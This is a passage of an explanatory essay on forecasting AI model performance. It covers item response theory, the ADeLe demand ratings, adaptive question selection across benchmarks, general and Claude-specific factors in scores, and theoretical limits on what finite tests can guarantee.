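where $\theta$ is the ability, $b$ is the difficulty and $a$ is the *discrimination*, which sets how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. With $a = 1$, someone of ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. With $a = 2$, the first and last figures become 88% and 12%. METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the task's length as the difficulty.

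Statisticians estimate all these numbers together from a table showing which test-takers answered which questions correctly. If enough questions or test-takers overlap, statisticians can compare two models that took different tests. Raw percentages don't allow this, because a score of 50% on a hard test may reflect more ability than 70% on an easy one.

However, the usual version of the method can't estimate a question's difficulty until models have tried it, so it can't predict success on a new question. The estimates also depend on which models took the test, and developers release new ones every few months.

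### Rating what a task demands

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Nature, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues estimate a question's difficulty from the question itself. They built a collection of rated questions called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels".

Each question is rated on 18 scales. Eleven cover general capabilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover fields of knowledge, such as natural science. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how much material it contains, since ten easy sums marked as one question are harder to get right than a single easy sum. A separate score measures how hard the answer is to guess.

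The levels run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{l-1}$ could solve a question at level $l$, or one in 10 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 4. The researchers have not yet calibrated this rule, and it fits one of their own examples badly. In a classic puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Zhou and colleagues suggest that working out where Sally will look for the marble may be level 4 for understanding minds, yet most five-year-olds can do it. The predictions use only the order of the levels, so they don't depend on the rule.

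GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, following written instructions with three example questions per level. On a sample of the questions, its agreement with a human consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The human raters were five of the paper's authors, so outsiders might agree less with GPT-4o.

The researchers then build an ability profile for each model. For each scale, they keep only the questions that are at least as demanding on that scale as on any other, and plot the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability on that scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. One Llama model had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would lower that percentage to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

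Such profiles can explain results that seem to conflict. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. The model had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in three kinds of reasoning. A typical GSM8K problem requires levels 2, 1 and 0 in these, while a typical OlymMATH Hard problem requires about level 4 or 5 in some of them.

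GPT-4o rates the demands of a new question, and a *random forest*, a program that combines many decision trees, turns the ratings into a probability that the model being tested will succeed. The researchers train a separate forest on each model's past results. The forest doesn't use the ability profile, which serves mainly to explain the model's successes and failures.

Zhou and colleagues scored each forecasting method by how often it gave a higher probability of success to a question the model being tested solved than to one it failed. Guessing would score 0.5. The forests scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, about the same as a Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. They scored 0.81 on tasks withheld from training, compared with 0.79 for the Llama model and 0.74 for a method based on word embeddings. On withheld benchmarks, the forests scored 0.75,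 and the other two methods' scores fell much more.

The forests' lead over the Llama model on withheld tasks is small, but people can read the demand ratings, and once the ratings exist the forests take seconds to train instead of hundreds of hours. The forecasts are better for batches of questions than for single ones. On withheld benchmarks, predicted success rates differed from actual ones by about 4 points on average. But if we pair a question the model got right with one it failed, a score of 0.75 means that the forecast gives the higher chance of success to the failed question in a quarter of pairs.

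Ordinary work will probably be harder to predict, because many real tasks are ambiguous in ways that the researchers screened out. They removed about a quarter of their original questions, mostly because the question or its official answer looked faulty or two automatic graders disagreed about the response. The 15 models tested also date from early 2025 or before, and the collection has few questions at level 5 or above, so harder questions would be needed to find the limits of current models.

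### Benchmarks that measure something else

Zhou and colleagues also compared the demands of the 20 benchmarks with what their creators claimed they measured. They counted a benchmark as sensitive to an ability if its questions had an average level of at least 2 on the scale for that ability and a standard deviation of at least 1. They counted it as specific if the average was below 2 on the scales for all the abilities its creators did not claim it measured. No benchmark did well on both criteria.

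| Benchmark | What it claims to measure | Scales that met the sensitivity criterion |
|---|---|---|
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Attention and searching through text |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about time | Everyday knowledge |
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences |
| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | Logic and abstraction, but also attention and spotting relevant information |

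These criteria are strict. A set of logic problems all at level 3 fails the sensitivity test because its demands don't vary, although it does measure logic at that level. A doctor calculating a dose has to find the right numbers in the patient's notes, so attention may be a legitimate part of medical calculation. The results are stronger evidence against the common practice of averaging several benchmarks under a label such as "reasoning", which mixes different abilities at different levels.

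The questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, differed mainly in how unusual they were. GPT-4o answered 98.3% of them correctly, and Zhou and colleagues interpret the many familiar-looking questions as a sign of contamination. But the ratings only measure how common GPT-4o judges a question to be, which is weak evidence about what any model trained on.

### Forecasting 112 tasks from 16 questions

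Item response theory works better when the model is new but other models have already answered the questions. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They fitted a version of the theory that models several abilities to 55 of the models and used it to predict the scores of the other ten. They repeated this with 20 random splits.

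For each new model, a program chose questions one at a time from some of the tasks and used the answers to predict the model's scores on other tasks. In the version with a single ability, a question's information is proportional to $a^2P(1-P)$. With $a = 1$, that is 0.25 when the model has an even chance of answering correctly and 0.09 when it has a 90% chance, so questions are most useful when the chance is near even. The researchers' version chooses the questions that should most improve predictions across all the target tasks.

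After 16 questions, the predictions for 112 held-out tasks were off by less than 7 percentage points on average, and after 128 questions by less than 6. When the program also considered how many tokens each question would use, it needed 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000 to get the error down to 7 points.

Even a perfect forecast would have missed by about 3 points, because the researchers checked each forecast against only 128 questions. Their method estimated a model's score on a task about as accurately as testing the model on about 30 random questions from that task would. Testing a model that way on 112 tasks would take over 3,000 questions, while their method used 16. But its average error of 7 points is too large for choosing between two leading models that differ by 3.

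Although the held-out tasks were new to the models being tested, the method had already estimated each question's difficulty from the other 55 models' answers. That information doesn't exist for a task no model has tried. Many of the tasks were also closely related. MMLU subjects made up 57 of the 163, so the method could use a model's answers in college chemistry to predict its score in college physics.

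Krumdick and colleagues left out long tasks, and they excluded models that reason at length from the main study. In a small check on Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy did not fall significantly when the model used reasoning. With 16 questions, the hardest model to predict was Qwen2-Math-7B, which its developer had specialized in mathematics.

### One factor behind many scores

A few questions can predict many scores because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In Krumdick and colleagues' data, a single factor (a weighted combination of scores) explains almost 70% of the variation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a similar pattern in the 39 benchmarks used for Epoch's capabilities index. The first factor explained about half the variation, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar.

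The second factor was much smaller and only borderline significant. It gave positive weight to agentic tasks, such as using a computer, and negative weight to vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Claude. Epoch AI estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the general factor look stronger than it is.

The number of factors a study finds depends on its sample of models and tests. Zhou and colleagues note that one earlier study of language models found three factors, interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while another found only one.

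Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general factor. Models may have a single underlying ability that helps with everything. Or they may have many unrelated abilities that developers train at the same time because customers want them all. The statistics look much the same either way. If every pair of $m$ benchmarks has a correlation of $\rho$, the first factor explains a share of

$$\frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}$$

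Suppose a model's coding score depends only on how much its developer spent on coding data, its legal score only on spending on legal data, and so on. Rich developers spend more on every kind of data, so the scores still correlate, say at 0.5. With 39 benchmarks, the first factor then explains $(1 + 38 \times 0.5)/39 = 51\%$ of the variation, about what Epoch AI found, even though training on coding data doesn't improve the legal score.

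The Claude factor is some evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch AI considers this evidence weak. It thinks developers' heavy spending on specialized training data might be stronger evidence, but developers could be spending that money even if the training generalizes well. The small experiment with five reinforcement-learning environments is also evidence for the second explanation, since training in one environment raised scores in the others by only about 3 points on average.

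The best evidence for a shared ability comes from the experiment in which 61 models received the same practice before each of 24 benchmarks. With equal practice, the benchmark results agreed much more closely about which models were better. That agreement should have weakened if uneven practice had been its main cause. Perhaps pretraining gives models a broad common ability and later training adds narrower skills.

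Which explanation is right matters most for unusual tasks. If developers train models for all the common tasks, the general factor will predict results on those tasks well but overestimate results on the rest. An insurer that handles ordinary motor claims could then rely on it more than one that insures racehorses. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark also follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what it was trained on.

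In the ADeLe study, the forests may have trained on close relatives of a withheld benchmark, because the 20 benchmarks came from nine papers and six of the benchmarks test reasoning about time and dates. Even so, the forests' score fell from 0.84 to 0.75 on withheld benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to combinations of demands that were missing from the training data, and expect more varied questions to help. If they are right, forecasts will be even less accurate for a task unlike any benchmark.

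### What a finite test can guarantee

Wu and colleagues define a capability relative to a family of tasks and prove when results on some of the tasks can support a guarantee about the whole family. They show that such a guarantee is possible for average success. Suppose an evaluator's pool of test items is half coding and half law, and a customer's work is 80% coding and 20% law. The evaluator can draw items at random from the pool and count each coding result 1.6 times and each legal result 0.4 times. If the model solves 70% of the coding items and 50% of the legal ones, the weighted average approaches $0.8 \times 70 + 0.2 \times 50 = 66\%$, the customer's expected success rate, as the sample grows. The evaluator can reweight the same results for a customer who needs mostly legal work.

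To estimate the success rates of $m$ customers to within $\varepsilon$, with a chance of at most $\delta$ that any estimate is further off, the evaluator needs a number of samples that grows no faster than

$$\frac{(1+V)\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

$V$ measures how badly the pool matches the customers' work. It is the largest average of $(w-1)^2$ for any customer, where $w$ is the weight of an item drawn from the pool. For the coding customer, this average is 0.36. If another customer's whole workload were a kind of task that makes up 1% of the pool, the average would be 99, and this bound would be about 70 times as high. If the pool contained none of a customer's tasks, no weighting could help.

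This guarantee holds for any model, but it assumes that the evaluator fully knows the family of tasks and can sample from it at random. Benchmark authors seldom sample tasks this way, and nobody can draw a random sample of all future tasks.

The negative result is about claims that a model always follows a rule. There are $10^{20}$ ways to choose two numbers of up to ten digits to add. Suppose a model gets every sum right except those in one block of a billion, whose location is unknown. A million tests have at most a $10^6 \times 10^9 / 10^{20}$ chance of hitting that block, or one in 100,000. The model's average success rate is almost perfect, but the claim that it always adds correctly is false, and someone who knew where the block was could make it fail every time.

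Wu and colleagues prove the result for Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates. Even a small circuit can contain such a fault, because the fault only requires checking whether the input lies between two values. Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for neural networks but have not proved them.

Knowing how a model works can make it possible to predict its success on untried tasks from a few tests. Suppose a model has to report whether certain digits of a binary number contain an odd number of 1s, and the evaluator knows its only possible fault is counting the wrong set of digits. Any wrong set gives the wrong answer for exactly half of all inputs, so a faulty model would pass 20 random tests only about once in a million times. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a large language model does arithmetic.

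ADeLe relies on the weaker assumption that a model will do about equally well on two tasks with the same demand ratings. Results on the withheld benchmarks partly support this for text questions with checkable answers, but Zhou and colleagues have not tested it on long tasks that involve tools.

The insurer can avoid that assumption by testing the model on 100 of its own claims from last year, drawn at random. Its estimate of the success rate will then have a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. The estimate will hold for next year as long as the new claims resemble the old ones.
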